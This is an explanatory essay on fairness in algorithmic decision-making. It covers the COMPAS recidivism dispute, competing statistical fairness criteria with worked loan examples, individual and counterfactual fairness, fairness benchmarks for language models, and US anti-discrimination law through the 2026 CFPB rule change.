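Both papers responded to the public argument about COMPAS, an American tool that scores the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the two years after they were scored, using the method explained in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists counted anything above 4 as "higher risk".

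In these data, the positive outcome is a new arrest, so a false positive is someone who was labeled higher-risk but was not arrested again. The mistake harms that person because Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest) | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
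| New arrest despite a low-risk label (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
| Precision | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, citing the figures in the second and third rows. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, "unequivocally" rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It cited predictive parity, shown in the last row, meaning that defendants labelled higher-risk had nearly the same chance of a new arrest for either race. ProPublica answered that things looked very different to defendants whom the tool had wrongly classed as future criminals.

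Both calculations were right and used the same records. Chouldechova's formula, applied to the base rates, precision and true positive rates in these records, gives false positive rates of 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Since the base rates were 51% and 39%, a tool with roughly equal precision for both groups had to have at least one error rate that differed between them. Chouldechova also calculated that, to keep precision equal at 59% and lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate, the tool would have to label as low risk about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

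This explains the disagreement but does not show that either side's measure was right. Chouldechova was concerned with what happens when people act on the labels. If a judge added 12 months to the sentence of everyone with a higher-risk label, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who did not reoffend. Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

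*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mishandled a cutoff date, which left too many reoffenders in the data. Correcting this lowered the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changed precision. It hardly affected the error rates, because these are calculated separately for people who did and did not reoffend, so adding more reoffenders of the same kind changes neither rate. Arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime. American police solved only 19.4% of property crimes and 46% of violent crimes in the FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, so some people recorded as false positives may have reoffended without being caught.

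Defendants can also have complaints that don't depend on comparing groups, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers them. In ProPublica's data, the label was wrong for about 35% of all defendants. A defendant could object to being detained on such weak evidence even if every rate in the table were equal across groups.

### When different error rates are no sign of bias

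The conflict would matter less if some of these rates had little to do with fairness. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel have argued that this is true of error rates, using an idea called infra-marginality. Suppose a lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, which is 90%, 50% or 10%, and approves only applicants with a 90% chance.

| Chance of repaying | People in Group A | People in Group B |
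|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 45 | 30 |
| 10% | 15 | 60 |

About 60 people in Group A and 30 in Group B will repay, as in the loan table. The lender approves 36 of the 60 (60%) but only 9 of the 30 (30%), so it falls far short of equal opportunity. Yet it treats any two people with the same chance of repaying the same way. A lender prejudiced against Group B would hold that group to a higher threshold, and the evidence would be among the people it only just accepts or refuses. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they differ when the groups' risks are distributed differently.

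To approve 60% of repayers in Group B, the lender would have to accept 18 people who each have a 50% chance of repaying. Nine of them would default, leaving nine more people in Group B with a default on their records. If the lender earns $300 on each repaid loan and loses $700 on each default, it would lose $3,600 on these 18 loans. Goel argues in a talk abstract, published in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)*, that requiring equal error rates can "harm the very groups they were designed to protect". Goel would usually prefer to treat people of similar risk alike, but accepts that calibration alone does little to guarantee fair decisions.

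The argument is convincing when the lender really does know the risks. In practice it has only estimates, and they may be worse for one group. Perhaps the 30 people in Group B with a "50% chance" are 15 who will certainly repay and 15 who certainly won't, and the lender can't tell them apart because its records leave out informal loans. The numbers in the table would be the same, but now the low true positive rate reflects missing data, and better records would let the lender approve 15 more people who repay. Infra-marginality therefore moves the dispute from which rates should match to whether the risk estimates are equally good for both groups. (Researchers have also tested whether ordinary people accept the argument, as a later section describes.)

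### Hedden's coins

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), lists eleven criteria that researchers have proposed and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a prediction to be fair. In his example, people are divided between two rooms, and each person holds a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses each mark as a score and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Nobody could predict the tosses better, and the algorithm ignores which room a person is in.

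Suppose Room 1 has 12 people with 75% coins and 8 with 12.5% coins, while Room 2 has 10 people with 60% coins and 10 with 40% coins. These are the average results.

| Rate | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Selection rate (predicted heads) | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| True positive rate | 9 of 10 = 90% | 6 of 10 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
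| Precision | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

The scores are calibrated but violate demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates are equal and the theorems don't rule out meeting all these criteria at once. Since the algorithm is plainly fair to the people in both rooms, Hedden concludes that fairness can't require these equalities. He allows that an unequal rate may still be evidence of unfairness.

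If Hedden is right, the conflict matters much less morally. The theorems show that some rates must differ, but that difference would not prove that anyone had suffered an injustice. His claim covers only predictions, however. A fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and most people who argue about loans or bail care about the decision.

Eleonora Viganò, Corinna Hertweck and two colleagues have replied that predictions about coins and people are morally different and need different fairness rules, an objection Hertweck (2023) summarizes in *People are not coins*. Each coin in the example is marked with its own true chance, whereas a lender has to infer an applicant's chance from other people's records. If those records describe one group badly, the lender's scores do not give true chances as the marks on the coins do, and unequal error rates may be the first sign of the problem.

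### Hellman on belief and action

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, law professor Deborah Hellman (2020) defends comparing error rates as this kind of warning sign. She argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were measuring different kinds of things. Equal precision is relevant to what a judge should believe about a defendant with a given score, while error rates are relevant to what the judge should do, and fairness is usually about how people act.

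Hellman compares the ratio of false positive to false negative rates. In ProPublica's data, this ratio was 45 to 28, or about 1.6, for Black defendants and 23 to 48, or about 0.5, for white defendants. The tool erred towards harshness with Black defendants and towards leniency with white defendants. Hellman thinks such a gap suggests that the data may be biased or that the tool may be compounding an earlier injustice, but that the gap isn't unfair in itself. The coin example also has a gap, with a ratio of 3 in Room 1 and 1 in Room 2, even though nobody has been treated unfairly.

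Hellman's distinction helps explain why both sides in the dispute had a point, but it leaves the conflict unresolved. A judge deciding whether to release someone acts on a belief about that person, and still has to choose how much a difference in error rates should count against a score that is equally informative for both races.

Her practical proposal does more to weaken the conflict. She wants more accurate tools, including ones that use race to decide which other features to rely on. Unstable housing, for example, might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black ones. If the lender's model were accurate enough to approve 95% of repayers and only 2% of defaulters in both groups, precision would be 98.6% in Group A and 95.3% in Group B, a gap of about 3 points instead of 23. But the applicant who wanted equal selection rates would be worse off, because the gap in those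 rates would grow from 18 points to 28.

### Settling for approximately equal rates

Exact equality is a strict standard, and few auditors would object to a difference of one percentage point. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that their three conditions can nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect. In practice, "nearly" can still allow sizable differences, and the theorem does not establish how large a difference people should tolerate.

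Accepting an 11-point gap in precision could have allowed COMPAS to have equal error rates. If the tool had made errors about Black defendants at the same rates as about white defendants, its precision would have been 70% for Black defendants and 59% for white ones. Chouldechova likewise found that allowing even small differences in precision leaves a wide choice of error rates, and she thought that giving up equal precision might sometimes be the best option. The loan example is harder because its base rates are further apart, so equal error rates there come with a 23-point gap in precision.

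With a tolerance of 10 points, the lender could also satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds together. It could be slightly stricter with Group A, approving 45 repayers and 6 defaulters, and slightly more generous with Group B, approving 25 repayers and 17 defaulters. The selection rates would be 51% and 42%, the true positive rates 75% and 83%, and the false positive rates 15% and 24%, so every gap would be under 10 points. The applicant and the developer could both accept this result, but precision would be 88% in Group A and 60% in Group B, widening the auditor's gap from 23 points to 29.

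Small tolerances are also hard to check. Group B has only 30 repayers, so one decision changes its true positive rate by more than 3 percentage points. A test that allows for group size, like Ferrara's, would show when the sample is too small to tell whether a model approximately meets two conflicting definitions.

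## Fairness as similar treatment of similar people

An applicant who is refused a loan may point to a neighbour with the same job and savings who got one, and ask why the lender treated them differently. Some definitions of fairness address this complaint by comparing people instead of groups, but they differ on who counts as similar. The survey *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes several options. Two people may count as similar if their records match in everything except the protected attribute, or if they are close on some agreed scale. A person may also be compared with the person they would have been as a member of another group.

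### Leaving out the protected attribute

The simplest rule, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, is to leave the protected attribute out of the model's features. Two applicants whose records differ only in that attribute then get the same decision.

The rule fails because other features, which researchers call proxies, can reveal a person's group. Suppose 90 of the 100 people in Group A live in the north of a city and 90 of the 100 in Group B live in the south, and that within each group, people in both districts repay at the same rate. Suppose also that 57 of the north's 100 residents repay, and 33 of the south's 100. A model that uses only the district, and approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, would approve 90% of Group A and 10% of Group B.

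Real proxies are often less obvious. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues, 2026) mentions employment history and spending patterns in credit scoring, and schools and hobbies in hiring. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) proposes a framework for detecting and reducing "proxy capacity".

Ferrara describes a stricter check than unawareness. For each decision, a program calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score, and a second program tries to predict the person's group from those amounts alone. If its predictions are better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even if their selection rates are equal. Even a model that used only income would fail this check wherever incomes differed between groups.

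Unawareness can also create unfairness. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes an insurer that cannot observe aggressive driving but knows that aggressive drivers tend to choose red cars. People of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 for members of that race. A member with an aggressiveness of 3 then scores 5, the same as a driver of another race with an aggressiveness of 5. An insurer that ignores race charges both the same. An insurer that knows each driver's race can subtract the 2, and Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary linear regression would make this correction automatically.

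### A partial defence of unawareness

Researchers have also objected that leaving out information makes predictions worse for everyone. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, show that predictions often get only slightly worse and that unawareness can narrow the gap between groups' selection rates. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, so a developer can often choose a fairer one with little loss of accuracy.

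Logistic regression is especially likely to exaggerate a difference between groups. It gives group membership a single weight, which shifts every member's total by the same amount before the model converts that total to a score. The same shift changes scores near 50% the most. A shift that raises one score from 90% to 95% would raise another from 50% to 68%, so a modest difference between groups can change many decisions near a 50% threshold.

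Höltgen and Oliver found this effect when they trained a model on New York census data to predict from education and sex whether someone earned at least $50,000. The model predicted a high income for men with an associate's degree, but for women only if they had a master's. It predicted high incomes for 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women. Without sex as a feature, the figures were 38.9% and 44.9%, and accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%.

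They repeated the comparison with full sets of features on two American datasets and one Swiss one, using both logistic regression and gradient boosting. Leaving out sex, race or citizenship never reduced accuracy by as much as 1% and typically cut the gap in selection rates by 15% to 80%.

They also approximated a disputed Austrian system for sorting jobseekers, which would have denied costly training to people with the worst predicted chances of finding work. Their gradient boosting model, trained on Swiss data, put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in that group when gender was one of its inputs. Without gender as an input, the figures were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the model ranked people's chances almost as well.

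These results are improvements only if the goal is closer selection rates. Höltgen and Oliver don't claim that unawareness alone makes a model fair, and they accept that using a protected attribute may do more good than harm in some medical settings. Danesi and colleagues argue on mathematical grounds that a developer should instead start with every relevant feature, including sensitive ones, because dropping features can hide unfairness and make it harder to explain. A lender can use both arguments by keeping group membership in its records, training the model with and without it, and comparing the results.

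### A distance between people

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed the best-known alternative, individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar decisions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) connects it to Aristotle's idea of justice as consistency. The formula is

D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′).

Here x and x′ are two people, and M(x) is the chance of each outcome the model gives x, such as a 70% chance of approval and a 30% chance of refusal. D measures how far apart two such sets of chances are. The distance d measures how different the two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they have nothing relevant in common.

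Suppose two applicants are at distance 0.1, and the model gives the first a 0.7 chance of approval and the second 0.5. One of Dwork and colleagues' choices for D is half the sum of the differences between the applicants' chances of approval and of rejection. Here D is ½ × (|0.7 − 0.5| + |0.3 − 0.5|) = 0.2. This is more than 0.1, so the second applicant's chance of approval is too low or the first's is too high. Chances of 0.65 and 0.55 would be acceptable, because D would then be 0.1.

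The definition uses chances because a firm threshold almost always violates it. If every decision is a yes or no, D is 0 for two people with the same decision and 1 for two people with different ones, so any two people at a distance below 1 must get the same decision. In a line of applicants who each differ slightly from the next, the lender would have to approve everyone or refuse everyone. With chances, the probability of approval can rise gradually along the line, but the outcome for applicants in the middle is then partly random.

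The distance d has to come from outside the formula. Dwork and colleagues distrust the company making the decisions, so they want an outside party, such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation, to supply it. They also want it to be public and open to revision. They say that one of the most challenging parts of their proposal is to justify assuming that such a distance is available, and they expect that in practice it will only be society's best approximation.

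Whoever chooses the distance settles most of the moral question. An applicant in Group A might earn $32,000 a year and one in Group B $27,000. If the distance depends on income, the distance between them is more than zero. If it depends on what they would earn without discrimination, and employers underpay Group B by $5,000, the distance is zero. The formula works equally well with either choice. It even works if every member of Group A is at distance 1 from every member of Group B, in which case the lender could approve all of one group and none of the other.

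A good distance may have to take group membership into account. Dwork and colleagues imagine one culture that steers its most talented students into engineering and another that steers them into finance. An employer that looked for talent among people in finance, without considering their culture, would pick the wrong people from the first culture. For affirmative action, Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting the distance so that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group. Some colleges do something similar by adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores.

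The lender's records may also lack the information needed to calculate the right distance. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that a realistic distance will often not be a simple function of the features a model receives. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions another approach, using a human arbiter. But 200 applicants form 19,900 pairs, so an arbiter could judge only a sample of them. The arbiter's own idea of fairness would also determine the outcome.

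### Nearest neighbours in place of an agreed distance

Most researchers who test individual fairness calculate the distance between people from the features already in the dataset. A common measure, called consistency, compares each applicant's decision with the decisions for the applicants whose records are closest. If the model approves someone and four of their five nearest neighbours, the gap is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The consistency score is 1 minus the average gap over all applicants, so a score of 1 means everyone got the same decision as their neighbours.

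A high score can be misleading. A model that refuses everyone scores 1. In the divided city, a model that approves everyone in the north and refuses everyone in the south also scores close to 1 if district is among the features used to find neighbours, because nearly everyone's neighbours come from their own district. The score can also depend on units. Measuring income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars gives income more weight, unless the analyst first puts the features on a common scale.

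An analyst can avoid the problem of segregated neighbours by looking for matches only in the other group. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) used prisoners' records to pair each person in a protected racial group with the most similar person outside it. It measured similarity with a distance that adjusts for the spread of each feature and the correlations between features. All four models it tested showed statistically significant differences in predictions between the matched people. The method is less reliable when the two groups have very different records, because the most similar person in the other group may not be very similar.

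### What the decision would have been

Counterfactual fairness compares a person with a version of themselves. Kusner and colleagues call a decision fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, with everything that group membership causes changed too. Their formula is

P(Ŷ(G ← g, U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G ← g′, U) = y | X = x, G = g).

U is the set of background causes that group membership does not affect. Ŷ(G ← g′, U) is the decision the person would get if their group were g′ and their background causes stayed the same. Both sides of the equation concern the same person, whose real features are x and whose real group is g. The equation must hold for every possible decision y and every other group g′.

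To apply the formula, an analyst needs a causal model, usually drawn as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a lender that looks only at income, arrows run from group and from u to income, and from income to the decision. Here u covers skill, effort, luck and anything else that affects income but does not depend on the group. In this example, income in thousands of dollars is 30 + u, minus 5 for people in Group B, and the lender approves anyone with an income of at least 28.

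An applicant from Group B earns 27, so the lender refuses the loan. To find the counterfactual decision, the analyst first solves 27 = 30 + u − 5, which gives u = 2. The analyst then changes the group to A, which raises the income to 30 + 2 = 32. The lender would have approved the loan at that income, so its rule is not counterfactually fair.

A flip test is simpler. It changes the group in the record and leaves every other entry as it was.

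| | Group | Income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real applicant | B | 27 | Refused |
| Flip test | A | 27 | Refused |
| Counterfactual | A | 32 | Approved |

The lender's rule passes the flip test because it does not use group membership. Any model that leaves out the protected attribute will pass for the same reason, so the test cannot show whether such a model relies on proxies.

A rule can also be counterfactually fair but fail the flip test. Suppose the lender decides on u instead of income and approves anyone whose u is at least −2. This means an income threshold of 28 for Group A and 23 for Group B. The rule is counterfactually fair because changing someone's group does not change their u. But it fails the flip test. A Group B applicant who earns 25 has a u of 0 and gets the loan. If an auditor changes only the recorded group to A, the lender calculates a u of −5 from the same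 income and refuses the loan.

Researchers often use "counterfactual" for both tests. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives Kusner and colleagues' formula but explains it as changing only the protected attribute, "everything else remaining equal", which describes the flip test. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's "counterfactual counterpart" as the same record with the protected attribute switched. A reader who learns that a model is "counterfactually fair" therefore has to check whether the test changed the person's income as well as their group.

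### The cost of counterfactual fairness and the assumptions behind it

Kusner and colleagues tried their definition on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores. They believed that race and sex affected all the marks, so they could not use the marks directly. One of their methods used the gap between a student's actual marks and the marks predicted from race and sex alone. Another method inferred a hidden quantity, "knowledge", that the marks partly reflect.

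| Model | Typical error in predicted grades |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Counterfactually fair, using the gaps | 0.918 |
| Counterfactually fair, using "knowledge" | 0.929 |

The fair models' errors were 5% to 6% larger than those of the model that used all the features. This is a small sacrifice of accuracy if the causal model is right, but researchers cannot confirm this from data alone. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations can fit the same records, and that even experiments would not generally settle which set is correct.

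In the loan example, this choice can change whether an applicant would have got the loan. Suppose u is spread evenly on either side of zero. The equations "income = 25 + u" and "income = 25 − u" then predict the same spread of incomes for Group B. But a Group B applicant who earns 29 would have earned 34 in Group A under the first equation and got the loan, and would have earned 26 under the second and been refused. The second equation is implausible, because whatever raises pay in one group would lower it in the other. Since the income records fit both equations, an analyst has to use knowledge of the job market to reject the second.

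The philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). A causal diagram represents sex or race as a trait separate from its social effects, so that an analyst can change the trait and work out the effects. They argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman, or to belong to a race, in a particular society. If low pay is part of what being in Group B means, an analyst who removes it changes what the groups are, and so does not learn how a member of Group B would have fared in Group A.

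Kusner and colleagues had already defended treating race and sex as causes. They regard "changing someone's race" as shorthand for many narrower changes, each of which might be possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. For example, researchers can change the name on a job application to see how employers respond to the race they perceive.

This reply works better for the flip test than for counterfactual fairness. An experiment that changes only the name on an application can show that an employer discriminates without anyone having to imagine a different life for the applicant. Counterfactual fairness also requires an estimate of what the applicant would have earned or learned in that different life, which no such experiment can provide. The lender could still use the $5,000 adjustment, but would have to defend it as a judgment about which disadvantages are unjust.

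### Whether individual and group fairness conflict

Benítez-Peña and colleagues write that individual and group fairness are often mathematically incompatible. If a model selects people from different groups at different rates, equalizing those rates requires treating the groups differently. Two people with the same features and score can then receive different decisions because of their group, which violates individual fairness.

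This argument assumes that people with the same recorded features are similar. Dwork and colleagues proved that the two kinds of fairness can agree if the two groups are, on average, close together under the chosen measure of distance between people. For example, if every member of Group A can be paired with a member of Group B so that the average distance within pairs is 0.05, an individually fair model's selection rates for the two groups can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The loan model approved 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B, so the 18-point gap would then prove that it had treated some similar people differently. If the groups are far apart, individual fairness allows a large gap.

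Reuben Binns argued in 2020 that the conflict is only apparent. In Benítez-Peña and colleagues' summary of his view, it may come from applying fairness measures to data shaped by social inequality rather than from a clash of principles. The lender with thresholds of 28 for Group A and 23 for Group B illustrates this. If u has the same distribution in both groups, the lender approves the same share of each. Someone who thinks the pay gap is unjust will compare applicants by u and find that the policy also treats similar people alike. Someone who thinks incomes are fair as they stand will compare applicants by income, and will object to both the different thresholds and the demand for equal selection rates. Both views are consistent, and neither person has to trade one kind of fairness for the other.

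Binns's argument moves the disagreement to the cause of the pay gap, which is more useful to argue about. A practical difficulty remains, because a Group B borrower who earns $23,000 has to make the same repayments as a Group A borrower who earns $28,000, even if employers are entirely to blame for the difference.

### When identical treatment is the mistake

Dwork and colleagues chose the word "awareness" because they thought a fair model might need to know about differences between people. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that researchers who test language models have largely forgotten this. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks (sets of test questions) for language models and found that 32 treated differences between groups as unfair. Many worked like a flip test, changing the group mentioned in a question and checking whether the answer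 changed.

Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem* gives an example of how this approach can backfire. After news reports in 2018 that an Amazon recruiting tool had marked down résumés containing phrases like "women's tennis", developers became determined to treat all groups the same. But a screening tool built on that principle may not distinguish a "Women in STEM" group from a "Men in STEM" group when either appears on a résumé.

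Wang and colleagues wrote eight benchmarks of 2,000 questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half the questions and the same in the other half. Four benchmarks are descriptive, with questions about facts, such as which religious groups have the stronger case for asylum from a given country, or when American law allows an employer to consider religion. Another example is which of two items, a baseball cap or a hijab, a shop with a no-hats rule might forbid someone to wear at a job interview. The other four benchmarks are normative, with questions that depend on values, such as whether it is more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume that an atheist is one.

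They used two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions the model answers correctly when the groups do differ. Contextual awareness measures whether the model differentiates between groups only when it should. It is the number of correct answers counted in the first score, divided by that number plus the number of times the model favoured one group when it should have treated both alike. Suppose a model answers 700 of the 1,000 "different" questions correctly and wrongly favours a group in 400 of the 1,000 "same" questions. Its difference awareness is 0.70 and its contextual awareness is 700/1,100, or 0.64. Random guessing would score a third on both.

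Wang and colleagues tested ten language models in late 2024. Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. The team also gave three of the larger models instructions meant to reduce bias, such as a warning not to consider protected characteristics. These instructions lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation denied it after receiving the instructions. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness.

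Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The objection to the older benchmarks doesn't depend on those scores, because a model that ignores group differences can still get full marks on most of the older tests. The factual questions support this objection best, since a model that gives the wrong answer about employment law is mistaken. The normative questions are easier to dispute. For example, one benchmark treats it as correct to make extra efforts to recruit groups underrepresented in an occupation, but many people oppose such efforts. Wang and colleagues accept that users may hold other values and advise them to choose the benchmarks that suit their purpose instead of averaging all eight.

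## Discrimination in law and moral philosophy

The lender in the loan table approved 56% of Group A and 38% of Group B. Many machine learning researchers would call that gap discrimination, but a lawyer for a refused applicant in Group B would need more evidence. Xiang and Raji (2019), in *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, argue that American statutes define discrimination mainly by motive, intent to exclude, and causation. A gap can be evidence of these, but the lender may also have a good explanation for it.

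The statutes also cover only certain kinds of decisions. Facebook once let advertisers exclude users by "ethnic affinity". The lawsuits and government charges that followed applied only to advertisements for housing, jobs and credit, so Facebook restricted targeting only for those.

### Treatment and impact in American law

Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. A loan officer who turns away an applicant out of dislike for Group B commits disparate treatment, even if Group B's approval rate equals the other group's. *The Fairness Field Guide* explains the related legal idea of "but for" causation, in which an act causes an event if the event would not have happened without it. Here, a court would ask whether the applicant would have got the loan if they had not belonged to Group B.

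Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient reason. The Supreme Court first accepted such a claim in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black workers than white ones. It could not show that either requirement was related to job performance.

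Ekstrand and colleagues stress that unequal impact is only one part of such a case. The plaintiff begins by showing that a practice affects groups unequally. The defendant can reply that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same purpose. (Xiang and Raji's summary makes the defendant liable if the plaintiff *cannot* show such an alternative, which must be a slip.)

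People often use the four-fifths guideline, the source of the 80% convention mentioned earlier, for the opening step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The approval rates in the loan table fail this test, with a ratio of 0.68 (38/56), and the lender would have had to approve 45 people in Group B to pass. But the agencies wrote the guideline for employers, so it applies to a lender only by analogy, and an employer who fails it can still justify the gap.

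The lender can reasonably reply that its model helps it avoid bad loans, since 77% of the 94 people it approved repaid, compared with 17% of the 106 it refused. In employment law, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022), an unequal impact is legal if it comes from a factor closely enough correlated with job performance.

The case may then depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose the applicant's expert trains another model on the same records. It approves 52 people in Group A, of whom 46 repaid, and 42 in Group B, of whom 26 repaid. Both models approve 94 people, of whom 72 repaid, so the lender's profit is the same. But the ratio of selection rates is now 42/52, or 0.81. Höltgen and Oliver's experiments suggest that such alternatives often exist, since they narrowed gaps between groups with almost no loss of accuracy.

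The model's developer would still object, because the true positive rates are now 77% in Group A and 87% in Group B. American law offers little support for this objection. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) notes that no legal framework corresponds to "disparate mistreatment", some researchers' term for unequal error rates.

### The legal risk of equalizing rates

The lender could also narrow the gap by setting a lower threshold for Group B. But it would then be using group membership to decide individual applications, which looks like disparate treatment. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* concludes that eliminating both disparate treatment and disparate impact is generally impossible.

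The best-known example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion process because they would have led to promotions for white and Hispanic candidates but no Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

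Some researchers concluded that correcting a model's decisions after the fact might be illegal. Xiang and Raji report that other legal scholars read the ruling more narrowly. The Court gave weight to the time and money the firefighters had spent preparing for the test, and applicants scored by an algorithm have usually made no such investment.

A model can run this risk even if it never receives people's group membership. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022) argues that some fairness methods for neural networks work by inferring a person's race or sex from other information and then changing the cutoff for that group. The paper argues that this is disparate treatment under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. The expert's alternative loan model is probably safer because it applies one rule to everyone, although the expert needed to know people's groups to choose it.

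Xiang and Raji trace the tension to two purposes of anti-discrimination law. Anti-classification holds that nobody should sort people by protected attributes. Anti-subordination aims to dismantle hierarchies between groups, even if that requires unequal treatment. Leaving the protected attribute out of a model fits anti-classification, while setting a lower threshold for a historically excluded group fits anti-subordination. The rules on race and sex also protect majorities, and many landmark cases had white male plaintiffs. Xiang and Raji therefore advise researchers to consider whether they would want the majority to use their formulas against a minority.

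In 2019, American universities could still consider race as one of many factors in admissions. The Supreme Court ended this in 2023 with *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, which moved the law further towards anti-classification.

### American rules since 2025

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

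A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this policy to credit. The regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", for almost fifty years. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21, 2026, removes the test and adds a statement that the Act does not recognise it. By then, the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

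The CFPB argues mainly from the credit law's wording. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, partly because those laws refer to the effects of actions. The credit law bans discrimination "on the basis of" certain attributes, and the CFPB finds no similar reference to effects in it. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report, which said that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB accepts the report as evidence of what Congress intended but gives more weight to the text. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit law allows disparate-impact claims.

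The bureau also worries that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims will consider group membership when they write their policies. This risk is real if a lender responds by setting separate thresholds for different groups, but much smaller if it looks for a better single model.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Fair-housing groups and two companies sued in Washington in May 2026. The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

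The same rule limits special purpose credit programs, which lenders had used to reach people who would otherwise be refused credit. According to the CFPB's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. If Group B were a racial group, a bank could not set up a program for members of Group B, even to make up for past exclusion.

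Other laws still allow disparate-impact claims. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders that they remain liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. An applicant from Group B who was refused a mortgage could therefore still bring a disparate-impact claim, even though the CFPB rules out such a claim for an ordinary personal loan. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules. Romero's (2026) *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* reports that mortgage lenders have sued to block the rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices.

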